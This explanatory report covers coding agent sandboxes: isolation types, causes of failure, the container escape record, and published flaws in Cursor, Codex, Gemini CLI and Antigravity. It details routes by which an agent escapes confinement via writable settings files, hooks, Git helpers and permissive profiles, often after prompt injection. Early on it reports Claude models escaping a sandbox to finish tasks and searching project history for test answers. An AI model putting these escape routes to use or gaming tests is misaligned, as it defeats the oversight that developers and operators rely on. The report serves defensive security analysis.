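# Configuration errors and the failure of coding agent sandboxes

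## What is a coding agent sandbox, and what counts as a configuration error?

A coding agent sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, processes and networks a coding agent can reach while it works. A coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, is an AI system that reads and writes files, runs commands and installs software to complete programming tasks. The host is the machine on which the sandbox runs. A sandbox escape occurs when activity inside the sandbox has an effect outside it that the sandbox should have prevented.

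A sandbox escape can start with a bug in the operating system's isolation mechanisms, a mistake in the vendor's code, or a setting that someone left too permissive. Each needs a different fix, so it matters which is the most common. Finding out requires some knowledge of how sandboxes work and a definition of "configuration error" precise enough to count cases.

### What the agent does, and why vendors confine it

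A coding agent often runs on a developer's laptop. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes how this works at OpenAI. The model runs in the cloud, while a program on the laptop, called the harness, passes messages between the model and the developer. The harness also runs the commands the model requests, for example to run a test suite or edit a file. These commands run under the developer's account, so without a sandbox they can do anything the developer can do, including reading saved passwords and deleting work unrelated to the task.

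Other agents work on a server. When Claude runs code in the claude.ai chat service, it uses Anthropic's machines, not the user's computer, and the file system lasts for one session. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, this sandbox protects the company's infrastructure and protects customers from one another.

One reason to confine an agent is prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* gives the example of a README, the introductory file of a software project, containing unusual instructions that an agent might incorporate into its actions. Coding agents are exposed to this because much of what they read comes from strangers, whether as web pages, other people's code or tool output.

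The other reason is that an agent can do harm nobody asked for, even with no attacker involved. Anthropic reports having seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. One of the 39 papers surveyed in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) measured how often agents take harmless-looking actions outside the scope of their task, and found a rate as high as 17.1% under realistic prompting. Anthropic's engineers observe that more capable models misread situations and make obvious errors less often than less capable ones, but are better at finding routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

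Vendors also train models to resist injection, but some attacks still succeed. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in about 0.1% of single attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark, and in 5–6% of cases after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. A sandbox's protection does not depend on the model's judgement. As Rashidi argues, a successful injection gains the attacker nothing if the system around the model blocks the action regardless of the intent behind it.

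### Four kinds of isolation

The kernel is the core of an operating system. Programs cannot open files, start other programs or send data by themselves, so they request these actions from the kernel through system calls. If a program can trigger a kernel bug with a system call, it may be able to take over the whole machine. Kinds of isolation differ largely in how much of the host's kernel the isolated code can still reach.

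Per-process limits are the lightest kind. The operating system starts a command with reduced rights, and every program which that command starts inherits the reduction. On macOS the built-in Seatbelt framework does this from a file of rules. Linux offers several separate parts, and vendors combine them:

- Landlock lets a process give up rights to parts of the file system or to network ports. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, explains that the process can later add restrictions but can never remove them.
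- Seccomp filters system calls, so that a process can make only those on a list.
- Bubblewrap gives a process its own restricted view of the file system, and can also cut it off from the host's network.

None of these Linux parts is a finished sandbox. *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox", and bubblewrap's maintainers describe their program as a toolkit whose protection depends entirely on the arguments another program passes to it. The vendor has to choose parts and combine them, and its choices can change. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, found that Codex used Landlock and seccomp on Linux in November 2025, but OpenAI later told Linux users to install bubblewrap. On Windows, OpenAI found no built-in mechanism that suited a coding agent, so its engineers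 assembled one from special user accounts, file permissions and firewall rules.

Per-process limits block a command from the files and connections that the rules deny it. The command still shares the host's kernel and usually many of its files, since a coding agent has to use the compilers and other tools already on the machine. gVisor's developers, who make a competing kind of isolation, describe such a program as "only one system call away from host compromise". They have an interest in saying so, but their technical point is sound, because a filter reduces the kernel features the command can reach but leaves it exposed to any bug in those it can still use.

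A container goes further by giving a group of programs its own view of the file system, the running processes and the network, but it still uses the host's kernel. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) checked the kernel version from inside each of five sandbox products. Daytona, the one that runs on ordinary containers, returned the host's exact version string. A published kernel bug that an ordinary program can trigger therefore also applies inside such a container, unless the host has the fix. A container's strength also depends on its settings. An operator can remove nearly all special privileges and cut off the network, or can give the container access to a folder of the host's secrets. Anthropic rates the strength of containers as "setup dependent" and that of its own packaged per-process sandbox as "good", so a container is not necessarily stronger than a per-process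 sandbox.

User-space kernels put a second kernel between the program and the host. The best-known is gVisor, an ordinary program that reimplements the Linux system calls in a different programming language, Go. If a process inside requests its own identification number, gVisor looks it up in its own table and returns it without involving the host's kernel. For some requests, gVisor has to make system calls of its own, but only from a restricted list. To break out, an attacker would have to exploit gVisor and then the host's kernel, and the two share no code. The program inside still shares the processor with the host, so attacks that infer secrets from hardware behaviour remain possible. It also shares any files and connections the operator has granted. gVisor also makes programs slower. According to Anthropic's guide, simple system calls take about twice their normal time, and work that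 constantly opens and closes files takes 10 to 200 times its normal time.

A microVM is a small virtual machine that has its own kernel and uses the processor's virtualization features to isolate one workload. Firecracker, a common engine for microVMs, can start one in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MiB of memory. A bug in the microVM's kernel does not directly endanger the host. However, the microVM shares the host's hardware and depends on the hypervisor, the host software that manages it and emulates devices such as disks. It also shares any folders the operator connects to it, and an agent that can write to one can damage its contents even if the isolation holds.

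This order, from per-process limits up to microVMs, is a rule of thumb. Anthropic gives gVisor and virtual machines the same top rating, in both cases "with correct setup". Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked how many of 14 kernel features that past exploits had relied on were reachable from inside each product:

| Product | Kind of isolation | Features reachable, of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 5 |
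| E2B | MicroVM (Firecracker) | 7 |
| microsandbox | MicroVM (libkrun) | 11 |
| Daytona | Container | 11 |
| Arrakis | MicroVM (Cloud Hypervisor) | 12 |

The figures need careful interpretation because a reachable feature is not necessarily exploitable, and a microVM has its own kernel while a container shares the host's. They still show that two products of the same kind can differ more than two products of different kinds, so a buyer can learn little from the engine's name alone.

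With any engine, the operator still has to decide what to let into the sandbox. gVisor's *Security Model* says, "A sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture," and this applies to all four kinds. If an attacker inside the sandbox can reach a vulnerable service on the host over the network, they don't need to break the isolation.

### Egress filters and approval prompts

Vendors add two more layers around the isolation. The first controls egress, the network traffic leaving the sandbox. A common design blocks all network access except through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays traffic. The proxy checks each destination against an allowlist of approved domains and blocks traffic to any domain not on it.

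Programs must not be able to bypass the network filter. Wiesen's first version for Windows only changed settings that well-behaved programs check before connecting. A program with its own networking code could ignore those settings, and many harmless ones would have. Wiesen called that protection "advisory", and OpenAI replaced it with firewall rules, which required asking users for administrator rights during setup.

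Even a filter that every program must use has limits. By default, Anthropic's proxy checks the destination's name but doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so a program may be able to disguise where it is sending data. Approving a domain also allows access to everything the domain offers. If a site accepts uploads from anyone, a program allowed to contact it can also send it files. For this reason, Anthropic's engineers came to think of each allowlist entry as a "capability grant" instead of just a destination.

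The second layer is the approval prompt, which asks the user before the agent does something. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that the sandbox sets the technical limits, while the approval policy decides when Codex must stop and ask before crossing them. Anthropic explains that Claude Code checks permissions before a command runs, based on the command's text, while the operating system enforces the sandbox on the running process. The sandbox can therefore block a command that passed the approval prompt but does more than its name suggests.

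Permission prompts depend on the user's attention. Anthropic's usage data showed that users approved about 93% of requests. Most requests in ordinary work are presumably harmless, so that figure alone does not prove carelessness, but Anthropic's engineers concluded that people paid less attention the more prompts they saw. Adding a per-process sandbox to Claude Code cut the number of prompts by 84%, because commands inside the boundary no longer needed individual permission. Vendors build sandboxes in large part to reduce these interruptions, but with fewer prompts, safety depends more on the boundary being correct.

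Some products can also prompt the user to approve running an individual command outside the sandbox. For example, when a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again without the sandbox.

### Five causes of failure

Everything described so far can fail, and the failures have different owners. Five causes cover them. The examples in the table are invented.

| Cause | Meaning | Example | Who could have prevented it |
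|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation flaw | A bug in the isolation technology itself | A kernel bug lets a program in a container overwrite the host's memory. | The developers of the kernel, container software or hypervisor |
| Enforcement flaw | A bug in the code a vendor wrote around the isolation technology, such as a path check, command filter or network proxy | A filter that should admit only example.com also admits notexample.com. | The vendor |
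| Boundary design error | A sandbox that works as built but leaves reachable something that can act outside it | The agent can write to a folder of scripts that a backup program on the host runs every night. | Whoever drew the boundary, usually the vendor |
| Permissive default | A setting that ships looser than the protection users would expect | A product sold as "isolated" arrives with full network access switched on. | The vendor, or a user who checked the settings |
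| Override | A user's or operator's choice to loosen or switch off a protection | A developer tired of prompts selects full access for the afternoon. | The user, or an administrator who had locked the setting |

Bubblewrap's maintainers already draw a distinction like the one between isolation flaws and enforcement flaws. They hold the program that calls bubblewrap responsible for its own security model. In 2017, an application packaged with Flatpak, a system for distributing Linux software that relies on bubblewrap, could send keystrokes to the terminal that had started it. The CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities) concerns bubblewrap's protection as Flatpak used it, and the maintainers count it as Flatpak's vulnerability. They accepted a different CVE, from 2020, as their own. A coding agent's vendor is in Flatpak's position, responsible for the security model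 it builds on the sandboxing tool.

Enforcement flaws and boundary design errors are both usually the vendor's fault. In an enforcement flaw, some piece of code does something its author did not intend, as when the filter in the table accepted notexample.com. In a boundary design error, every component behaves as intended, so an engineer can read all the code without finding a bug. The nightly backup program runs its scripts and the agent writes to a folder it has permission to write to, but the agent should not have been given permission to write to the folder that holds those scripts.

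Permissive defaults and user overrides can produce identical settings. The sandboxes on two laptops may both allow unrestricted network access, one because the vendor shipped it that way and the other because the user removed the restriction. The remedy depends on who made the choice. The first vendor should ship a stricter default, whereas the second has to find out why its users don't think the protection is worth having.

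### The narrow and broad senses of "configuration error"

In the narrow sense, a configuration error is a permissive default or an override, where a stricter value for an existing setting would have prevented the failure. The broad sense also includes errors in how the sandbox's boundary was designed. Neither sense includes bugs in the isolation technology or the vendor's code.

"Configuration" can reasonably be used in a narrow or a broad sense. To a user, it means the options in a settings menu. To an engineer who builds sandboxes, it also includes deciding which folders, sockets and network addresses to pass to a tool like bubblewrap, so a bad decision there is a misconfiguration even though no user ever sees it.

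A sandbox may let the agent write anywhere in the project folder, including to a file from which the agent's own program loads its settings, outside the sandbox, the next time it starts. By changing that file, the agent can influence what later runs on the host without restrictions, even though nothing has malfunctioned. Anthropic warns users of its standalone sandbox about such arrangements and advises them to block writes to these files. This is not a configuration error in the narrow sense, because the user did not loosen any restrictions and a coding agent that could not write to the project would be useless. It is one in the broad sense, because somebody chose the writable locations and a better choice would have prevented the problem.

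This case is a boundary design error rather than a configuration error in the narrow sense. The user can block the file but the product does not do so by default, which could be seen as a permissive default. However, whether a default is permissive depends on what users would expect, and they expect the project folder to be writable. They would be surprised that one file in it can affect things outside the sandbox, and that is a result of the design.

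Two people can agree on the facts of every escape and still disagree about whether configuration is the main problem, if one uses the narrow sense and the other the broad. For example, if two of ten escapes came from permissive defaults, one from an override, four from boundary design errors and three from bugs, configuration errors would account for three of the ten in the narrow sense and seven in the broad sense. The two people would also recommend different fixes, since a stricter default does little for a user whose sandbox has a badly designed boundary.

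The way people collect cases can bias the count before anyone applies a definition. Rashidi reports that Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest with a category for coding agents, excluded exploits that needed "unsafe or permission-less modes". The rule is reasonable for a contest about bugs, but it means that overrides of this kind could not appear among the winning entries, however common they are in ordinary use.

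A known flaw that an operator has not patched counts as an isolation flaw, with the label "unpatched", rather than a configuration error. Suppose the kernel's developers publish a fix, an operator neglects to install it, and a year later an agent escapes through the old bug. The operator could have prevented the escape, but the isolation technology still failed. If the missing update counted as a configuration error, the technology's record would improve automatically, because no failure after the release of a fix would count against it.

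The label is worth keeping because such delays can be long. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that for vulnerabilities disclosed in a coordinated way, the developers of isolation engines typically had a fix ready on the day of publication. The sandbox products built on those engines took between zero and more than 471 days to adopt new versions, and for some hosted services an outsider could not determine the delay. In May 2026, the self-hosted edition of E2B still defaulted to a version of Firecracker that Firecracker's developers had last updated 399 days earlier. An operator who installs such a product with every setting at its strictest may still be running an engine with a published vulnerability.

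## What does the record of container escapes show about causes?

Security researchers were studying container escapes years before coding agents existed, and some products that confine agents today run on the same container software. Specialists have long considered careless settings one of the easiest ways to escape a container. But the public catalogue of vulnerabilities consists almost entirely of bugs, because a careless setting does not normally get a CVE. The record therefore shows how containers fail, but not what share of failures each cause accounts for.

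### Three ways out of a container

*A Compendium of Container Escapes* (Edwards and Freeman, 2019), presented at the Black Hat security conference, sorts known escapes into three groups. Some exploit a bug in the container engine, the software that creates and runs containers, such as Docker. Others exploit a bug in the kernel, which a container shares with the host. The remaining escapes need no bug, because the operator has given the container more access than is safe. *Towards Improving Container Security by Preventing Runtime Escapes*, by Reeves, Tian and colleagues, divides escapes in the same way.

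Edwards and Freeman concluded that engine bugs are "probably not how you'll get popped". They gave no counts, so this is the judgement of two specialists. Their conclusion also doesn't settle whether careless settings or kernel bugs are the greater danger. In Help Net Security's *A compendium of container escapes*, a podcast recorded at the same conference, Edwards called any kernel vulnerability "a portal gun that will break you out of containers". Edwards worked for Capsule8, which sold software for detecting such attacks.

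*A Container Security Survey* (Jarkas, Ko and colleagues, 2025) compiles a much larger catalogue of over 200 weaknesses. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes the catalogue as having five layers: orchestration (software such as Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines), applications, the engine and runtime, the host and its kernel, and hardware.

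Classifying a weakness by layer shows where it is, but not whose mistake it was. Marchand and colleagues used these layers to build a test of whether AI models can escape containers. Their engine and runtime layer includes both software bugs and careless settings.

### What careless settings give away

Edwards and Freeman listed four common "bad ideas" in setting up containers. The last column of the table matches them to the causes of sandbox failure.

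| Setting | What it gives away | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged container | Docker removes most of the isolation, and a program inside can load code into the host's kernel. | Override, or permissive default if a product ships this way |
| Excess capabilities | Linux divides the administrator's powers into units called capabilities. The broadest of them come close to full control of the machine. | Override, or permissive default if a product ships this way |
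| Exposed Docker socket | A program inside can give Docker orders, including an order to start a second container with full privileges. | Boundary design error |
| Sensitive host mount | A program inside can reach the host's own files, in the worst case including the kernel's settings. | Boundary design error |

All four are configuration errors in the broad sense, but only the first two are in the narrow sense. An operator who passes the Docker socket into a container usually wants the program inside to start its own containers. Docker still enforces every restriction on the first container, but the operator has given the program access to a service that acts outside that container.

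Edwards told Help Net Security that escapes of this kind are part of a pattern. Several Linux features let a sufficiently privileged process make the kernel run a program on the host. Blocking one leaves the others available, so the operator has to withhold the privilege itself.

Large companies have made the same mistakes. *Attacking Cloud Service Providers* collects attacks in which researchers found an exposed control socket in Google's Cloud Shell, and both an exposed socket and a privileged container in ApsaraDB, Alibaba's database service. An attack on Microsoft's Azure instead exploited a publicly known isolation flaw in an old, unpatched copy of the container runtime. Amazon's cloud division distributed a helper program to protect Java software against the Log4Shell vulnerability. The helper had privileges on the host, and a program in a container could use it to escape without a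 kernel bug.

Some escapes have more than one cause. Docker applies a seccomp filter to containers by default, but in 2019 Kubernetes switched that filter off by default. Edwards described a kernel exploit that failed in a container started by hand with Docker but worked under Kubernetes. Kernel developers could have prevented that escape by fixing the bug, and Kubernetes developers by leaving the filter on. The escape needed both an isolation flaw and a permissive default, so a tally that allows only one cause per escape would leave one of them out.

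### Bugs in runc

Docker and Kubernetes normally rely on runc, a small program that sets up each container and starts the software inside. This is risky because runc has high privileges on the host and handles files that a hostile container may partly control. CVE-2019-5736, a flaw disclosed in 2019, let a program in a container overwrite runc on the host. The attacker's code then ran outside the container the next time the host used runc. According to Edwards, the flaw shocked people who had trusted containers to isolate the software inside them.

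Andronchik and Lokhmakov classified 13 of the 16 CVEs in runc's history as escapes. In at least three of them, one from 2019 and two from 2023, an attacker could swap something at the right moment while runc was mounting one of the kernel's special filesystems in a new container, and so make runc mount the wrong thing. One of the 2023 flaws was an old bug that had returned.

Three more flaws of this kind followed in November 2025. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities a technical overview* (2025), published by the foundation that oversees Kubernetes, rates each 7.3 out of 10 for severity. An attacker triggers them by customizing what is mounted in the container, and the official title of one includes the words "container escape with malicious config". They are most dangerous for hosting services that let customers define their own containers. An agent has less opportunity to use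 them in a container that somebody else has set up.

Not every user received the fixes for these three flaws. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that Ubuntu had declined to fix the standard runc package in version 24.04, calling the change "too intrusive", while Docker's own installation package included the fix. Of two operators running the same version of Ubuntu, one could therefore be vulnerable and the other protected only because they had installed Docker from different places.

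A later runc flaw, CVE-2026-41579, is much less serious. A malicious container image, the template an engine uses to start a container, could make runc delete certain files or create certain links on the host. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-41579* (2026) rates it 3.3 out of 10 and says attackers cannot exploit it under Docker, which adds a protective read-only layer. Fixed versions of runc exist, but Debian's *CVE-2026-41579* still lists two Debian releases as vulnerable.

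### Bugs in the kernel

A kernel bug can break a container's isolation even if runc works correctly. Dirty COW, a flaw disclosed in 2016, let programs change memory they were only allowed to read. Containers and the host share some of that memory, so a program in a container could tamper with processes outside it.

*A Measurement Study on Linux Container Security* collected 223 exploits that work on container platforms and tested 88 typical ones. Fifty of the 88, or 57%, succeeded from inside a container, so putting a program in a container leaves many attacks possible. The 57% is not an escape rate, because the exploits were of several types and an attack can succeed without reaching the host.

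Researchers continued to find serious kernel bugs in 2026. In August, Tencent researchers reported using a flaw in the kernel's SCTP networking code to escape a container (The Hacker News, 2026). Antipov (2026), in *18 лет в ядре Linux*, dates the flaw to Linux 2.6.25, so it had gone unnoticed for 18 years. Krčmář, in *Chyba GhostLock umožňuje uniknout z kontejneru a získat roota*, describes another 2026 flaw that lets any logged-in user take full control of a machine and escape a container. In September, exploit code for another container escape became public before Ubuntu 26.04 had a patch (The Hacker News, *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape*, 2026). Strict settings can stop attackers from reaching some kernel bugs, as Docker's filter did in Edwards's example, but only a patch removes the bugs.

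Many specialists do not accept a container alone as a strong boundary, because containers share the host's kernel. MITRE's *MID-015*, guidance for device designers, explains that a kernel typically has a larger attack surface than a hypervisor. Aqua Security's *container isolation* quotes Google's statement that "A container isn't a strong security boundary" and Red Hat engineer Dan Walsh's slogan, "Containers do not contain." Aqua sells container security products and benefits from such warnings. The warnings from Google and Red Hat carry more weight because both companies sell services built on containers.

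Virtual machines have failed too. *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a kernel flaw, reported in October 2026, that let a virtual machine read the host's memory in live sandboxes at Vercel, a cloud hosting company. Researchers managed to run code on the host only in laboratory tests.

### Eleven flaws in five sandbox engines

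Andronchik and Lokhmakov also counted the CVEs published from 20 May 2024 to 20 May 2026 for the engines inside the five sandbox products they tested. They searched six kinds of source, including national vulnerability databases and the projects' own advisories. They classified each flaw by its effect: escaping to the host, leaking information from the host, crashing the host, crashing a neighbouring sandbox, or gaining privileges only inside the sandbox.

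| Engine | Kind of isolation | CVEs | Escape-class CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| runc | Container | 4 | 4 |
| Firecracker | MicroVM | 2 | 2 |
| Cloud Hypervisor | MicroVM | 2 | 1 |
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 3 | 0 |
| libkrun | MicroVM | 0 | 0 (unmeasured) |

"Escape-class" also includes flaws that give an attacker a foothold outside the sandbox, even if nobody has published a complete escape. Two of the three microVM entries are of this kind. The third, in the program that confines Firecracker on the host, let an attacker overwrite host files but not directly run code there. All three date from 2026, and until then Andronchik and Lokhmakov had assumed that Firecracker had no published escape.

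The table leaves out the Linux kernel, which had about 3,500 CVEs in the same two years, roughly 300 times as many as the five engines combined. Most of these kernel CVEs are probably useless for an escape. The rest threaten containers far more than microVMs or gVisor, which put a second kernel between the sandboxed code and the host kernel.

The study's figures for patch speed also need careful reading, because they depend on when developers announce a flaw. runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor have same-day fixes because their developers withhold the announcement until the fix is ready. Andronchik and Lokhmakov call this a "dataset artefact" rather than a sign of quality. gVisor's developers usually release the fix first, and for four recent flaws they did so 165 to 458 days before the CVE appeared.

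Slow updates left known flaws open in some of the products built on these engines. Arrakis had skipped 12 releases of Cloud Hypervisor, including one that fixed a critical information leak about 90 days before the study ended. Self-hosted E2B had gone at least 44 days without the fix for an escape-class Firecracker flaw. Daytona, which had the weakest isolation of the five, was up to date by default. A buyer therefore cannot assume that a product with strong isolation is kept patched.

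Andronchik and Lokhmakov warn against reading the table as a safety ranking, since a high count can also mean that more people have looked for bugs. They exclude libkrun from the ranking because its count of zero may only mean that nobody has searched. They found no academic study of it and no public fuzzing (automated testing with large numbers of unusual inputs). Cloud Hypervisor's count also depended on the search. A security researcher found its escape-class flaw by hand. The developers had written a fuzzing test for the affected component, but their public test system only checked that the test compiled and never ran it.

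The study also tested no exploits, and it excluded attacks between customers who share a machine and attacks that infer secrets from hardware behaviour. Because it covers only 11 CVEs, a few new disclosures could change how the engines rank. The difference between runc and gVisor is more convincing than the others because it fits their designs and their longer histories, in which gVisor has only one published escape, from 2018.

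### Why careless settings leave little trace

All 11 entries are bugs because the study counted CVEs. The study also found a serious configuration problem in Daytona, which runs every sandbox as a privileged container. This setting is hard-coded, so an operator cannot change it without modifying Daytona's source code. Privileged mode rules out four of the seven additional Linux protections that Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked. Daytona's code blocks a fifth, a limit on the number of processes, for a separate reason.

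Daytona's privileged mode does not appear in the CVE table. Andronchik and Lokhmakov saw no need to keep it confidential before publication because anyone can read it in the public code. Someone who judged Daytona by its engine's CVEs would find four runc flaws, all already fixed in the default installation, and would miss the setting that weakens Daytona most.

The developers of container software have good reason not to treat such settings as vulnerabilities. containerd, a program that manages containers for Docker and Kubernetes, has a published threat model that defines which problems its maintainers accept as their own. They regard access to its control socket as equivalent to full administrator rights, so anything an authorised user does with the socket is "by design". They consider it a flaw in containerd if a container gains privileges the operator didn't grant, but they have nothing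 to fix if it escapes using privileges the operator did grant. A vendor may still request a CVE for an unsafe default in its own product, but a socket that an operator exposes on one company's server is unlikely to be recorded in a public catalogue.

Broader counts have the same limitation. NanoVMs' *last year in container security*, which also draws on published vulnerabilities, lists 16 container escapes between the start of 2025 and early February 2026. Eight were in container runtimes, and the others were in software such as orchestrators. NanoVMs sells a competing kind of isolation, so it has an interest in a high count.

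Academic research adds little to this record. *A Systematic Mapping Study on Risks and Vulnerabilities in Software Containers* (Sroor, Das and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 129 studies from 2000 to 2024 and identified 66 distinct risks. It found that researchers had paid comparatively little attention to the host and to running containers, where privileged mode and exposed sockets matter. According to Andronchik and Lokhmakov, only nine of the 129 studies used empirical methods.

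### How common are careless settings?

Surveys and scans offer another source of evidence, but most come from companies that sell related products, and they measure different things:

- Splunk's *Container Security, Explained* cites an unnamed survey in which 67% of respondents had found a serious misconfiguration in their container or Kubernetes environment. Splunk sells monitoring software. The figure depends on what each respondent considered serious, and one mistake anywhere in a large company would be enough for a "yes".
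- BellSoft's *Container Security Issues Continue to Befuddle Software Developers* (2026) reports a survey of 427 professionals at a developer conference. Nearly one in four had experienced a container security incident, according to Underhill (2026), in *Why Container Security Remains a Challenge for Developers*. BellSoft sells Java software. An incident can have many causes, so this is not a rate of misconfiguration.
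- Kaspersky, which sells container security software, scanned 64 container images and reported on its research site Securelist that only one in ten was fully up to date. That is evidence about missing patches.
- *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), an academic survey, cites a scan that found 36,688 security issues in 26,153 images, or about 1.4 per image. The total combines misconfigurations with malware and other problems.

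Image scans also miss the settings that matter most for escapes. An operator normally chooses privileged mode, extra capabilities, sockets and host folders when starting a container, so the image doesn't record them. Measuring how common these settings are would require inspecting a large sample of running containers.

None of these four sources does that. Marchand and colleagues place misconfigurations and exposed control surfaces among the "easiest and most prevalent" failures. They agree with Edwards and Freeman, who wrote seven years earlier, and the cases at Google and Alibaba make their view plausible. The evidence that such settings make escape easy is strong, because code can escape a privileged container without exploiting a bug, but the claim that they are the most common cause still rests largely on expert opinion.

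## How can an agent affect the host while its sandbox holds?

A program in a container can take over the host through an exposed Docker socket while every restriction on the container still works. Coding agents have a more everyday version of this problem. An agent has to write files in the project folder, and other programs on the developer's machine read that folder and sometimes run code from it. If one of those programs is outside the sandbox, the agent can affect the host just by writing a file it is allowed to write.

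The fullest public account comes from Pillar Security, a company that sells security software for AI agents. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) introduced a series of posts, published on 20 July, about seven flaws that Pillar had found over several months. The flaws affected four products: Cursor, a code editor built for programming with AI; OpenAI's Codex; Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent; and Antigravity, a Google code editor with a built-in agent. In almost every case, the agent did not have to break the sandbox.

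### From a permitted file to a command on the host

Cohen and colleagues distinguish between what an agent can run, which files it can write, and what programs outside the sandbox later do with those files. A typical sandbox controls only the first two. The editor that displays the project, for example, runs outside the sandbox with all the developer's permissions.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to read project documentation in which an attacker has hidden an instruction. The agent follows the instruction and writes a settings file in the project folder. Later the editor loads that file and runs the command it names.

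Project files could start programs long before agents existed, because developers found it useful. A project's settings can specify how to build, test and launch the software, so that a new colleague doesn't have to work it out. Other settings save time. GitHub's *Improve Git monorepo performance with a file system monitor* (2022) explains that Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, normally has to search the whole project to find out what has changed, which is slow in a project with millions of files. Git can instead get a list of changed files from a helper program. The project's own settings can name that helper, as Cohen (2026) points out in *Git directories do not have to be called .git*, and Git runs whatever program they name.

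Git added a protection against some hostile settings in 2022. But when Grith, a security vendor, put a hostile helper setting in a project, Git ran the helper even with that protection on. Clearing the setting each time Git runs, as Claude Code does, stopped the attack.

Agents can now write settings that the older arrangement assumed a person had written and colleagues would review. Some tools also ask the user whether to trust a project before running anything from it, but the user can only judge what is in the folder at that moment, and an agent can add a setting later.

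### The seven findings

Cohen and colleagues group the flaws into four "failure modes". The table gives the vendors' responses and any public severity scores, out of 10.

| Product | Failure mode | What was wrongly trusted | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | Allow-by-default profile | Every macOS feature that Google had not thought to block | Google lowered the severity and did not patch it |
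| Antigravity | Project settings that are code | A file of editor tasks that the agent could write | Google lowered the severity and did not patch it |
| Cursor | Project settings that are code | A Python interpreter in the project folder | Fixed in version 3.1.2; severity 7.7 |
| Cursor | Project settings that are code | Git settings stored in a folder with an unusual name | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
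| Cursor | Project settings that are code | Automation settings in another agent's format | Fixed in version 3.0.0; severity 8.5 |
| Codex | Command trusted by name | A Git command that normally only displays information | Fixed in version 0.95.0, with a bounty; severity 8.6 |
| Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI | Privileged local service | Docker Desktop, running outside the sandbox | Cursor fixed it (severity 7.7); OpenAI paid for the report but called it informational; Google's team said its documentation covered the risk |

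Pillar's summary lists the Docker flaw as fixed, and Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* reported it as resolved, but Pillar's detailed post shows that only Cursor changed its product in response. If each flaw is counted once for every product it affects, Cursor fixed all four of its flaws, OpenAI one of two, and Google none of three.

### Profiles that allow by default

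A macOS Seatbelt profile can allow everything by default and list what to block, or deny everything by default and list what to permit. Antigravity's profile allowed everything by default, so Google's engineers had to anticipate every macOS feature that a program could use to escape the sandbox.

Their list missed at least one feature, which Lisichkin (2026) used in *Escaping Antigravity's Allow-Default Seatbelt* to make macOS start a program outside the sandbox. Apple's safeguard against this marks files created by a sandboxed program and refuses to launch them. Apple strengthened the safeguard in 2023 after a researcher found a way around it. The improvement did not protect Antigravity because it relied on restrictions that Antigravity's profile did not impose.

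Lisichkin recommends denying by default. Developers then have to find and permit every operation the agent needs, and Lisichkin warns that they may spend a week chasing unexplained failures. A forgotten entry usually stops something from working, so somebody notices it, whereas in a profile like Antigravity's it leaves a way out of the sandbox that ordinary use doesn't reveal.

### Project settings that are really code

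Four of the seven flaws are boundary design errors that follow the same pattern as the hidden instruction above. In two of them, the vendor had tried to block the dangerous files, but its list of them was incomplete.

Cursor comes with an extension for Python. When a developer opens a project, the extension looks for copies of the Python interpreter in the folder and runs each one to learn its version. The agent could replace an interpreter with its own program, which the extension would then run outside the sandbox. Lisichkin (2026), in *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it*, found that the extension recognises a Python environment by its contents, and got programs to run from folders called "data_cache" and "build_output". Blocking the folder names that Python projects normally use would therefore not have helped. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-73217* (2026) dates the public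 record of this flaw to 11 August, three weeks after Pillar's post.

Cursor blocked writes to Git's settings file, but only at its usual location. Git lets a project keep its settings in a folder with another name, and the rule did not cover that folder. Cursor's Git extension automatically looks for new projects and runs Git on them outside the sandbox, so any helper program named in the settings would also run outside it. Cohen describes the mistake as protecting a file name instead of what the file does. Cursor had already fixed a similar problem in version 2.5. MITRE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026), published in February, records that escape through poorly protected Git settings.

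The third Cursor flaw involved hooks, which are commands that a program runs automatically at a set moment, such as when the agent finishes its turn. Cursor could read hooks written for Claude Code, so teams using both products needed only one set. Cohen (2026) found in *The hook was already in the workspace* that the agent could write such a hook and Cursor would run it on the host. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48124* (2026), Cursor did this without asking for separate approval. Cohen calls this a "compatibility trap". A vendor may guard its own settings folder carefully but treat support for a competitor's format as a minor convenience, even though both can start commands.

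Antigravity is built on VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, and inherits a documented feature that can run a task whenever someone opens a project. Google had blocked the agent from writing to several sensitive files in the editor's settings folder, but Lisichkin (2026), in *A time bomb in .vscode*, found that the file that defines tasks was not among them. The agent could write a task that would run with the user's full rights once the user restarted the editor and reopened the project. Google could block this file too, but might still miss another file that starts programs. Letting the agent write only to files on an approved list would be safer, though Lisichkin does not consider that a complete solution either, since the editor would still run whatever the agent put in an approved file.

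### Commands trusted by name

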